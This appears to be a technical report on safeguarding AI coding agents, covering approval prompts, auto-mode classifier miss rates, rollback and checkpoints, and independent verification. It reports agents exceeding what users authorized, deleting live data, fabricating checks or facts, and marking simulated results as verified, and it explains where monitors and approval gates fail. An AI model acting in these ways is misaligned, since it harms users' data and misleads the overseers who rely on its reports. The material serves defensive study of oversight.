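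Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

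The testers had no data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also sells the product that did better and gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison. Even so, to match auto mode, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many prompts get little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%), so knowing about the risks didn't seem to help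 either. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, but the sample was not representative.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of its stretches of work to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation, but interruption counts don't measure how many problems users missed.

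### Automatic approval in current products

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The classifier doesn't check built-in read-only tools or actions covered by a narrow allow rule. It also doesn't check most edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them through version control. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

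The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It leaves out the tool output because that may contain planted instructions. A quick first pass leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

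When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The often-quoted catch rate of about 83% is 100% minus that 17% miss rate. The test set was 52 real actions that Anthropic calls overeager, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. About nine were missed, and with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The false-alarm rate is based on much more data, 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

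An outside test gave far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but a vague target, scope or risk. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
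|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions on vague requests | 81% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: only the actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

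Ji and colleagues point out that the results are compatible because the workloads are so different. Auto mode seems to do well when an action is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. The outside test dates from April. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a git command would discard unsaved work, so auto mode might do better if the test were repeated.

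Codex has a similar feature, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as a separate agent that decides on requests to cross a boundary. In the default sandbox, it reviews only requests to go outside the workspace. Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, so it can read a script instead of judging it by its name. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Those numbers show that it is unobtrusive, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

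### Ten overeager actions

A small miss rate adds up. If auto mode catches each overeager action 83% of the time, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 0.84

So at least one would pass about 84% of the time. With a true miss rate of 9%, the figure would be 61%, and with 30% it would be 97%.

The classifier's decisions may well be correlated. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. If it makes that mistake once, it is likely to make it again for the next action in the same session. In the extreme case, all ten actions would pass in 17% of sessions and none would pass in the rest. An average of 1.7 actions per session would still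 get through, as with independent decisions, but the damage would be concentrated in fewer sessions.

Blocks also affect later actions, since the agent may choose a safer route after the first block or reach the limit of three in a row. The 84% figure therefore applies better to ten actions in ten unrelated sessions than to ten in a single run.

Adding a human check behind an automatic one may help less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught six, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to people and classifiers alike.

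### When every step looks reasonable

Approval gates are well suited to errors that consist of one recognizable action. For example, Anthropic's default rules for auto mode cover both the agent's search for usable credentials and its irreversible deletion at PocketOS.

An approval gate would have been much less likely to catch the invoice agent's mistake, because each of the agent's actions was a normal part of the job. The agent was wrong about the "active" column, and approving actions one at a time doesn't test the beliefs behind them. False premises of this kind were the most common trigger of decisive errors in the London study. Auto mode would have let the file edits through without review, and its classifier would not have received the contents of the schema file.

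Developers seem to spend more effort correcting an agent's misunderstandings than stopping dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a revision, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. But a wrong premise is easier to catch in a plan than in a permission request, provided the plan states it. The invoice agent's plan was to "fetch the subscribers". If it had said "fetch everyone marked active", a colleague who remembered the change to "status" could have objected.

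### Gating by consequence

One way to cut the number of prompts is to base them on what an action could damage and whether anyone could undo it. For Mia's shop, the policy might look like this:

| Action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read or search project files, except those that hold secrets | Run |
| Edit code that is under version control, or run tests inside the sandbox | Run |
| Delete files or data that have no separate copy | Ask |
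| Deploy code or change a live system | Ask |
| Use a credential that Mia didn't provide for this task | Ask |

The second row depends on a saved copy as well as the project boundary, because an edit inside the project may not be reversible if it overwrites Mia's uncommitted changes.

Prompting only for irreversible actions could leave few prompts. Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 actions by agents that use its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 250 actions would trigger two prompts. A coding agent could need more, because the sample covered agents of every kind and because some reversible actions, such as deployments, also deserve a prompt.

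The hard part of approving a command is predicting what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which developers use to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. The same command removes only the build folder in one of the paper's two sample projects, but removes the source code and git history in the other.

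The CAPER system runs each command in an isolated container and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, CAPER restores the container to its earlier state. Researchers tested the system on 102 tasks in which a routine command started a tool that destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. The reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

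In another test, CAPER replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, and harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both CAPER and the classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the test compares two methods of review and doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

CAPER can't try out an action whose effects leave the container, so the researchers kept the network off. A request to delete a volume at a hosting company still needs a decision before it goes out. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

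Asking users to write their own policy may also work badly. In an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies that users based on consequences blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. This is a reason not to rely on each user to anticipate the dangers, though a well-tested default policy might do better.

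### Fewer and better prompts

The standard response to approval fatigue is to save prompts for decisions that matter. The tester experiment gives some support for this, since people caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts. But they still missed about 83% of them early on, so besides being less frequent, prompts have to give people something they can judge.

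Many prompts show only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, automatic approval was on, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In the survey of 203 developers, those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands, though they may just be more careful people.

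After interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying another 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible and let users reject either a single action or the whole approach. For example, if a user refuses to let an agent delete one table, the agent shouldn't take that as permission to try another. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

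When a prompt appears also matters. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. At PocketOS, a good prompt would have appeared just before the deletion, named the volume, identified it as the live database, and warned that deleting it would also delete its backups.

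## Checkpoints, rollback and actions that cannot be undone

A mistake that gets past a permission gate does less harm if someone can undo it. Most coding agents let users return to an earlier checkpoint, but checkpoints often save only part of what the agent changed.

### What each checkpoint covers

Suppose Mia's agent edits three files in the shop project and then runs cleanup.sh, which deletes the rest. Claude Code's rewind feature can undo the three edits but not the deletion. The feature tracks changes that the agent makes with its Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, but not changes that shell commands make, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. CodeBuddy Code, another command-line agent, has the same limitation, according to WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*.

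CodeBuddy Code lets users restore the conversation, the code or both. If a user restores only the code, the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist, while restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the project that the agent has no record of making.

| Type of checkpoint | What it brings back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent's context | All files and outside systems |
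| Edited files | Files the agent changed with its editing tools | Files that shell commands changed |
| Git commit | The committed version of files that git tracks | Untracked files, most file permissions, running programs |
| Container image | Files inside the container, including installed software | Running programs, and folders mounted from outside |
| Full sandbox snapshot | Files and running programs | Outside systems |
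| Database backup or branch | The contents of the database | Project files, and any messages already sent |

A git commit also protects against shell commands, but only for files that git tracks. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five kinds of bad agent step, rolled each one back, and checked whether the task could continue. Git's restore and reset commands failed in all 15 trials, mainly because they left behind new files that git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command, which deletes untracked files, made rollback work in 12 of the 15. The other three trials involved changed file permissions, which git mostly doesn't record. The clean command is also risky because it would delete Mia's own untracked files.

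A git worktree is a second working folder for the same repository. According to wal.sh, Claude Code can start an agent in a worktree, which keeps the agent's edits apart from Mia's uncommitted changes. But a worktree doesn't restrict where the agent can write. Both folders also depend on the history in the original .git folder, so deleting that folder would damage both.

Restoring files while programs keep running can cause trouble too. For example, a web server that read its settings at startup will keep using them after the settings file is restored to an older version. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) points out that restoring programs without their files also fails, because the files may have changed since the system saved the programs' memory. The paper's sandbox therefore saves and restores files and programs together.

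Users have run into many of these gaps. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of recovery features used in real runs of coding agents and similar systems. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint fully worked in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work as well. In Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

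Like other incident reports, these can't be used to calculate success rates. For 98 of the 128, GitHub issues were the only evidence from users. Logs had the best record, with no outright failures in 25 reports, because users could use them to work out what to repair.

### How much work a checkpoint can save

Suppose an agent is doing a 100-step task and gets each step right 97% of the time. Suppose also that it notices every mistake immediately and that each retry is independent of the last. Without checkpoints, it has to start over after every mistake.

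Let *E*ₖ be the average number of steps it takes to get *k* steps right in a row. The agent first has to get *k* − 1 right in a row and then take one more step. If that step is wrong, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, it starts again:

*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*ₖ

Solving for *E*ₖ gives (*E*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/*p*. Since *E*₀ is 0, the total for *n* steps is 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + … + 1/*p*ⁿ, which simplifies to:

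*E*ₙ = (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*)

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.97 and any mistake sends the agent back to the start, a 100-step task takes about 668 steps on average. If the agent saves its work every ten steps, a mistake only sends it back to the last save. Each block of ten then takes about 11.9 steps on average, so the whole task takes about 119.

The first few checkpoints provide most of the benefit. A single checkpoint at the halfway point would cut the average number of steps needed to finish the task, including repeated steps, from 668 to 239. Saving after every step instead of every ten would only lower it from 119 to 103. These figures don't include the time spent saving.

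### When a mistake comes to light late

Suppose instead that the agent learns of its mistakes only when it runs a check, and that the check itself is always right.

| When mistakes come to light | Start over each time | Save every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 668 steps | 119 steps |
| At a check after every ten steps | 763 | 136 |
| At a single check after step 100 | 2,103 | 296 if the agent can tell which checkpoints are clean, otherwise 2,103 |

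A block of ten steps is free of mistakes 74% of the time. If the agent checks each block before saving it and repeats it if it contains a mistake, a block takes 10/0.74, or about 13.6 steps on average, and the task takes 136.

If the agent checks its work only at the end, it will usually have saved a mistake in at least one checkpoint. If it can't tell which checkpoints are clean, it has to start over after each failed run, and finishing takes about 2,103 steps on average (100/0.97¹⁰⁰). If it can tell, it returns to the last clean checkpoint. Each of the ten blocks then fails about 0.36 times on average, and each failure means repeating that block and all the later ones. This adds about 196 steps to the original 100. Much of the value of a checkpoint therefore depends on checking the work before saving it.

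In the London study, agents made their mistake at a median of step 7 and saw the first sign of it at a median of step 16. An agent with those timings that saved every ten steps would have saved the mistake at step 10. Saving more often makes the latest checkpoint more likely to contain the mistake, because less time has passed in which a problem could show. Users therefore also need older checkpoints and a record of which ones passed a test.

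### Why a restored agent may fail again

The calculation also assumes that every retry is independent and has the same chance of success. But restoring a checkpoint can bring back the cause of the mistake, such as a bad plan, an unclear brief or a false statement in the conversation.

Returning the invoice agent to step 8 would restore its false conclusion about the "active" column and the plan built on it. Returning it to step 2 would remove both, but the agent would open the same outdated schema file and might well misread it again. If it misread the file nine times out of ten, it would need ten attempts on average to get past that step. Without a check on the column's meaning, it would have no reason to try again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

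A better rollback returns the files to an earlier state but gives the agent new information. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this without rewinding the conversation. After a rollback, the system describes the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts, and the harness adds this description to the model's context.

The researchers tried this in three video games, where the agent could return to an earlier point after losing. It scored 15 times as high as an agent without rollback in a Mario game and 1.4 times as high in the other two. Games suit the method because a lost life is obvious at once, while a wrong assumption about a database takes longer to notice. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of the notes from that of rollback.

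Because Planarian leaves the failed attempt in the context, old mistakes could still prompt new ones, as in the self-conditioning experiments.

### Actions that a restore can't reach

A local restore does not undo sent emails, payments or remote deletions, and it can lead the agent to repeat them. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes before the harness saves the result. The harness restores the last checkpoint, in which the payment is still on the to-do list, and the agent pays again.

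Ordinary programs also have this problem, but they usually repeat exactly the same request, so the duplicate is easier to recognize. A model writes the request again from scratch, and if the new version has a different reference number or description, the payment service may treat it as a second purchase.

In a small experiment, *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, recommends recording irreversible actions and replaying the record after a restore instead of sending the requests again. The record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback.

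Some frameworks for building agents save a run so that it can continue after a crash or a pause for human approval. They differ on whether completed work runs again, so developers can't assume that the framework prevents repeats. CrewAI's documentation says it resumes "without re-running completed work". The documentation for LlamaIndex Workflows instead tells developers to make earlier work safe to repeat.

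*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested particular releases of five frameworks and found no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a pause for approval but did after a crash. A developer who moves a payment agent from one framework to another, or who tests only the approval pause, could easily miss these differences.

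### Making outside actions safer

A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it, and could supply the details a good permission prompt needs. This helps only if the preview changes nothing, unlike "migrate diff" in the personal website case. A preview can also be out of date by the time the agent acts.

Some requests are safe to repeat. Setting a price to $20 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but raising it by $5 twice adds $10. For payments, a service can accept an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and doesn't charge again. Wang and colleagues warn that a key computed from the original request may not match if the model rewrites the request when retrying. The harness can avoid this by basing the key on what the agent is paying for, such as invoice 1043, so that every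 attempt to pay that invoice uses the same key.

A compensating action reverses an earlier one, as a refund reverses a charge. Planarian uses compensating actions to roll back changes to remote databases. A program between the agent and the database copies the rows that each request is about to change or delete, records which rows the request adds, and rejects requests that it can't reverse. To roll back, it undoes the changes from newest to oldest. The method assumes that nobody else changes the same data before the rollback. In a live shop, a customer might update an order after the agent does, and restoring the old row would erase the customer's change.

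Everyday tools are far behind this research. Hapuarachchi looked at 38 coding agents and comparable systems and found none that offers a way to compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems.

Compensation also comes too late for a message that someone has already read. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 cases in which something went wrong during a job and a planned email should not have gone out. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of the emails, and one that replayed work from a checkpoint sent 200. The paper's system, also called Atomix, holds such emails until the rest of the work has succeeded, and it sent none. It delivered every email in 500 matching cases where the email was valid. The result depends on the developer labeling each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails so that Atomix didn't hold them,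 300 of the 500 went out.

Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. An agent can finish a release while the announcement email is held, but it can't install software on a rented server until the hosting company has created the server.

Delayed deletion gives people time to object, as with the 48 hours Railway now allows. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. Two days would have been enough for PocketOS, where the loss was obvious by the next morning, but not for the invoice company, which heard about its mistake after a week. Backups likewise have to be kept for longer than it takes to notice an error. If a company keeps only five days of backups and finds an error after seven, every copy may contain it. Backups should also be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them.

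A database branch is a separate version of a database that starts with the same data. Neon, a service for PostgreSQL databases, and Dolt, a database with git-like history, offer branches. An agent can make its changes on a branch, and a person can inspect them before the live data changes. But the branch may contain real customers' email addresses. If the invoice agent had tested its nightly job on a branch while it had access to a working email account, it could still have sent the wrong invoices.

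### Tests of transactional sandboxes

Databases group related changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Several research systems apply the same idea to agents' commands, so that a failed command or task leaves the files as they were.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simple sandbox built for a very small model. It blocks commands that are on a list of dangerous commands and lets harmless ones run. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and if the command fails, it restores the copy. It restored the folder in all 20 attempts with a deliberately induced failure.

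But the sandbox counts a command as failed only if the program returns an error code. A command that successfully deletes the wrong folder returns a success code, so the sandbox would discard the copy. Copying a 250-megabyte project also slowed a software installation from 4.69 seconds to 6.51. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those times work out to 39%.

Chen and colleagues' Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent works on a shadow version of the files, while Cordon holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Cordon checks the combined changes against a set of rules, then applies or discards them. In one test, it stopped a cleanup command that stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted too many files. A similar rule could catch cleanup.sh, which might finish without reporting an error.

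Cordon passed all 15 checks in the rollback test that the git commands had failed. Its rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, compared with 11 to 22 for git. The full cycle of failed step, rollback and check was slower with Cordon, at 179 milliseconds compared with 100 to 111 for git, but either delay would matter little because a model takes seconds to respond.

Cordon also stopped the risky action in all 45 workflows that the researchers designed to contain one. That result is weak evidence of how Cordon handles dangers they didn't anticipate, because Cordon's rules also defined what counted as a violation. When users approved everything, the same workflows took 31.4 seconds on average, 23% longer than without Cordon. Much of that was spent waiting for approval.

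Saving running programs as well as files used to be slow, because systems copied everything each time. Dong and colleagues found that while an agent repaired software, on average only about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files changed from one step to the next. DeltaBox saves only these changes. It makes a checkpoint in about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model. A typical restore takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two existing sandboxes that the researchers tested. In runs that constantly backtracked to try other solutions, saving and restoring fell from between 39% and 51% of the total time to 1% or 2%.

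Planarian's overhead is similar. It added 1% to the time for system administration tasks and less than 3% for build and configuration tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for full snapshots. For tasks that also changed a remote database, it added 3%. Guo and colleagues measured these times by replaying recorded runs, so the results show that frequent checkpoints add little time, but not whether agents choose the right moment to roll back.

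Atomix has the most demanding recovery test, although the tasks were customer service requests for an online shop, not programming. The researchers made 30% of the agent's tool calls go wrong. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, and replaying from a checkpoint completed 16, so the two were about equal at recovery. Atomix was better at holding back emails.

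Atomix can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together, because all the services involved would have to support that. If a job ends with an email and a payment, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the payment fails after the email has gone out, it records what happened, and a person has to write to the customer.

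## Tests, independent checks and rules for stopping a run

A rollback can't begin until the agent, the harness or a person detects that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In most of them, evidence of the mistake appeared in the log before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it.

### Evidence that nobody used

For each run, an annotator read the whole log and recorded where the earliest fault behind the failure occurred, how it spread and when the failure became visible. The annotator also noted whether anything contradicted the fault, whether anyone noticed and what they did about it.

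The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 50-step run with those proportions, the fault would enter at step 9 and the failure would become visible at about step 42. In 42% of the runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never performed.

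In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the study's runs, all of which failed. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The new plan typically kept the false belief behind the old one. This doesn't show that repairs never work, because a run with a successful repair would usually have succeeded and so been left out of the study.

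The annotator then judged which controls could have addressed each fault. The annotator could assign several controls to the same run, but could label only one as the most direct.

| Control | Could have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract fixed before the work starts | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
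| Stopping rule | 40% | 14 runs |
| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These percentages are Claude's judgments from annotating logs. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, and a study of failed runs can't show how many false alarms a judge would raise in successful ones. Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between Claude and human annotators on the same questions. People had earlier labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of their label in 59% of those.

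Most of the tasks were research questions that agents answered by searching the web and running code, and few resembled long coding jobs in a terminal. Tests probably rank low partly because research questions rarely come with a test suite. For coding agents, the table is more useful as a list of practices to try than as a ranking.

### Agreeing on the result first

Suppose Mia asks an agent to add discount codes to her shop. Her database stores prices in cents, so a $20 mug is stored as 2000, but the agent assumes prices are in dollars. When a customer enters a $5 discount code, the agent's program subtracts 5 from 2000, and the customer saves five cents.

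A task contract is a written statement, made before the work starts, of the desired result and the limits on what the agent may do. Mia's could include the condition "With a $5 code, the checkout page shows $15.00 for the $20 mug." Setting the result beforehand makes it harder for the agent to change the goal to match what it has built. The condition would catch the five-cent discount, a forgotten requirement or an agent that stops too early.

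A contract fails if it describes the wrong job. In 13 of the 95 runs, the mistake happened before the work began, mostly because a managing agent garbled the task it gave its team or replaced it with a different one. If Mia's agent misread her request and wrote the contract itself, every later check would measure the work against the wrong goal. Mia should therefore write the conditions or at least read them, which takes much less time than reviewing the finished code.

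### A check at step 3

The contract would catch the wrong discount only at the end, after the agent had built everything on a false assumption. A quicker check is to look up one price in the database as soon as the agent makes the assumption. The table compares the two runs, assuming that adding the discount codes takes 20 steps.

| | Looks up a price first | Starts building at once |
|---|---|---|
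| Reads the code and assumes dollars | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–2 |
| Looks up the $20 mug and finds 2000 | Step 3 | – |
| Builds the discount codes | Steps 4–23 | Steps 3–22 |
| Tries a $5 code at the checkout | Step 24: $15.00 | Step 23: $19.95 |
| Rebuilds with prices in cents | – | Steps 24–43 |
| Tries the code again | – | Step 44: $15.00 |

The lookup saves 20 steps overall, but it would have added one step if the prices had been in dollars. Let *q* be the chance that the assumption is wrong. Without the lookup, the run takes 23 steps, plus another 21 if the assumption is wrong, so the average is 23 + 21*q*. With the lookup, it always takes 24. The lookup therefore saves steps on average if *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%.

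Whether a lookup saves steps depends on how much work relies on the assumption. If the agent could repair the code in four steps instead of rebuilding it in twenty, the lookup would save steps only if *q* were above 20%. An agent can't check everything it believes, so it should start with the assumptions that many later steps depend on and that a single read-only command can test. The calculation also understates the value of a check if the mistake could reach customers.

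Checks like this catch false premises, but they fail when the agent can't observe the relevant fact or misreads the answer, or when the fact changes after the check. In 32 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, that evidence was already available when the fault first occurred, so for those agents, using it mattered more than running another check.

### Tests after small changes

Running a test after each small change can catch broken code while only one edit could have caused it. But in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that only 6% to 14% of agents' file-editing turns were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

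In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how much agents' later work suffers from mistakes they miss. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of real Python projects. For each request, the model started a new conversation but kept the code from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every result, but the agents never received the grades.

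The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of whole chains. Twenty independent requests at 95% each would all succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so these figures alone don't show that mistakes compound. About 39% of chains finished without a missed request or a broken test. In the other successful chains, the agents repaired their mistakes along the way.

Requests failed about twice as often when they built on broken code, which is the clearer evidence that mistakes compound. Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same later requests on the human developers' code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher on the broken code than on the human code. Agent-written code that passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base as human code. The harm came mainly from undetected mistakes, which more testing could reduce.

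An agent's own tests are often too weak to catch its mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined about 6,000 runs by eight open models. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent had seen its tests pass.

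One reason is that code and tests based on the same misunderstanding agree with each other, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out. This is why the invoice agent's tests passed. Mia's agent could likewise test its code on a made-up product priced at 20. A test using the actual mug and the amount in Mia's contract would fail.

Testing can also do damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the harness prompted the agent to verify its work. The agent deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, including a script the task needed. It tried to rebuild the repository but still failed the task. Tests should therefore run on a copy.

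When an external test fails, the harness should give the agent the details. With one chance at a repair, agents told only that verification had failed fixed between a tenth and a third of the mistakes they had missed, while agents told which test had failed fixed between a quarter and a half. Sending just the failure message after every failed request still raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more tests that had been passing.

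### A reviewer that starts fresh

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of adding checks to a harness, using seven models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. For each group of designs, the table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved and the cost relative to a run without the added checks.

| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
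|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 if the harness rejects the first finish |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The critic was a cheaper model that started with a fresh context. It received the task and the agent's changes, and could run its own checks in the same environment but not alter the work. It then sent its findings to the agent. In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and its own checks passed. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original format had none. The agent reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the final tests.

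With so few tasks, differences of a point or two between designs mean little, and the critic's effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 20.7. The critics' advantage over early instructions and reminders is more convincing because all four critic designs improved the average on both benchmarks. More review helped a little further on Terminal-Bench, where agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one review, 65.8% with four critics and 66.1% with four rounds.

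These gains are possible even if the critic's verdicts are unreliable. If the critic finds a case that really fails, the agent can reproduce the failure and fix it, while a false alarm may only waste some time. But a model's verdict alone is a poor basis for releasing code. Cuadron and Gupta also found that models asked to accept or reject finished code were right only 53% of the time.

A fresh reviewer can catch requirements the agent misread and evidence it ignored, unless the reviewer makes the same mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a second agent can inherit the first one's misreading from its code, explanations or tests, and two agents that use the same model may share blind spots even if their contexts are separate.

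The chance that a mistake gets past two checks is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the tests miss 20% of mistakes and the reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, 6% of mistakes get past both. But if the reviewer misses 80% of the mistakes that the tests missed, because both rely on the same wrong assumption about prices, 16% get through, compared with 20% with the tests alone.

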